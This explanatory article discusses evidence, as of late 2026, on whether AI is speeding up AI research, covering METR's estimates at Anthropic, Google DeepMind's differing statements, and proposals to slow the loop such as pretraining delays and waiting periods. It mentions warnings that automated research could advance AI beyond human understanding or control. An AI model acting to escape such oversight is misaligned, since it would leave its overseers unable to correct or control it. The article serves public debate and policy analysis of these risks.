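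Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, surprisingly close to her figure of ten. The agreement is weak support for her figure, because METR had said in May that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately, as its 2025 trial of programmers had shown.

If AI keeps improving and speeds up researchers even more, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. She is extending the trend, which assumes that every stage of the loop keeps working.

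### More cautious readings

Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research entirely, because it is already better at this work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

He thinks METR's findings suggest that better models add much more research labour than he used to believe. The findings are also evidence against economists' prediction that a shortage of compute would cancel out any gain in labour, since labour has sped up progress without faster growth in compute. But a shortage could still come later, which he always thought more likely. Some of the recent progress also came because AI had become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. He concludes that the loop "still could go either way". Even if it doesn't accelerate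 by itself, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

Others had doubted that a speed-up on this scale was happening. In April, Anthropic employees reported that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The paper calls this very unlikely. Either AI's contribution grew enormously between April and November, or one of the two judgments is badly wrong.

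The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its lowest alternative figures are not.

Another explanation for the jump at Mythos Preview is that the model was bigger. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new class, larger than Opus. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. The piece also raises the possibility that Anthropic had tuned its models to its own tests. METR is confident that compute growth isn't the cause, which weakens the first explanation, but the second is harder to rule out because Anthropic maintains the index.

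AI still struggles with less technical research. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to test whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet do this. Training a model involves more code and more results that a program can score, so AI may help Anthropic more than it helps Epoch.

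### Google's two accounts

By contrast, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which Google DeepMind published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from using AI to automate it. The report also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Nearly seven weeks after the release of Argon, the model in that report, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave RSI much more credit. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called it a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities. He was speaking to the Financial Times after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he didn't claim that the loop runs without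 people, and he said people would keep oversight of it.

The two statements may use different standards. "End-to-end" acceleration means the whole process gets faster, from an idea to a finished model. Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps with many steps, which the October report also accepts. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so Google may have learned something new in between. But four releases in five weeks don't prove faster research, because a company can make several versions from the same underlying work. The setting probably mattered too, because the report is a safety document, in which acceleration would count as a risk, while an interview about a run of new models is a chance to impress people.

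AI could still be contributing to Google's research despite the October finding. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year just to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying some of that extra effort. Google also has its own compute, and companies may differ in how well they use AI in research.

The two companies' accounts are still hard to reconcile fully. In late October, Gemini 4 Argon was level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch's public index and only slightly behind the leaders. Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February. If Anthropic had been moving twice as fast as before and Google hadn't sped up, the gap should have grown, unless Anthropic was keeping its biggest gains unreleased, which Mowshowitz's point about internal models makes plausible. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers may therefore be the better estimate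 for the industry, while 1.9 may be right for Anthropic.

### Is it still science fiction?

Mollick wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was no longer science fiction. He was right if the term means AI that substantially helps people build better AI. His own evidence was fairly thin because it consisted of companies' plans and descriptions of their work. METR's assessment is much stronger evidence, even with its redactions.

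Nobody has yet shown that the loop accelerates by itself. METR compared two periods at one company and found a higher rate in the second, but the rate could have doubled and then levelled off, or it could still be rising. To tell which, researchers would need to see whether the rate keeps climbing for another year or more without a matching increase in compute or staff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that the acceleration is happening. Its staff also warn that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which would make a further rise harder to detect.

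Mollick predicted that the curves would get steeper "if the loop does close". At Anthropic they seem to have become steeper while people still do essential parts of the work, so a steeper curve alone doesn't show that full recursive self-improvement has arrived.

### Attempts to slow the loop

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

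Anthropic had taken the same view of competition, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so too. By September, Amodei was more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He proposed outside evaluators with access similar to employees', limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators.

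In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that the AI industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei, despite his worries, hadn't delayed Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf pointed out that supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's experience at Anthropic gives this objection some weight, since the company decided what METR could publish and dropped one of the planned checks.

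On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the follow-up to his September call for a slowdown.

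The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so researchers can improve their methods for six weeks and then use them in the delayed run. The delay can still be expensive for Anthropic if a competitor releases a better model first, so Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the size of the delay.

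Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. This would add a gap between one round of improvement and the next. The rule would have more effect as AI shortens the rounds, because a 14-day wait makes a six-month round about 8% longer but a one-month round nearly 50% longer.

Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. If that rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland expects it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with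 wide uncertainty.

Lifland supports the waiting periods but considers them far too short. The group thinks making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down. It wants a pause now to gain time to negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes companies can make the risks very small if they slow down and make good choices.
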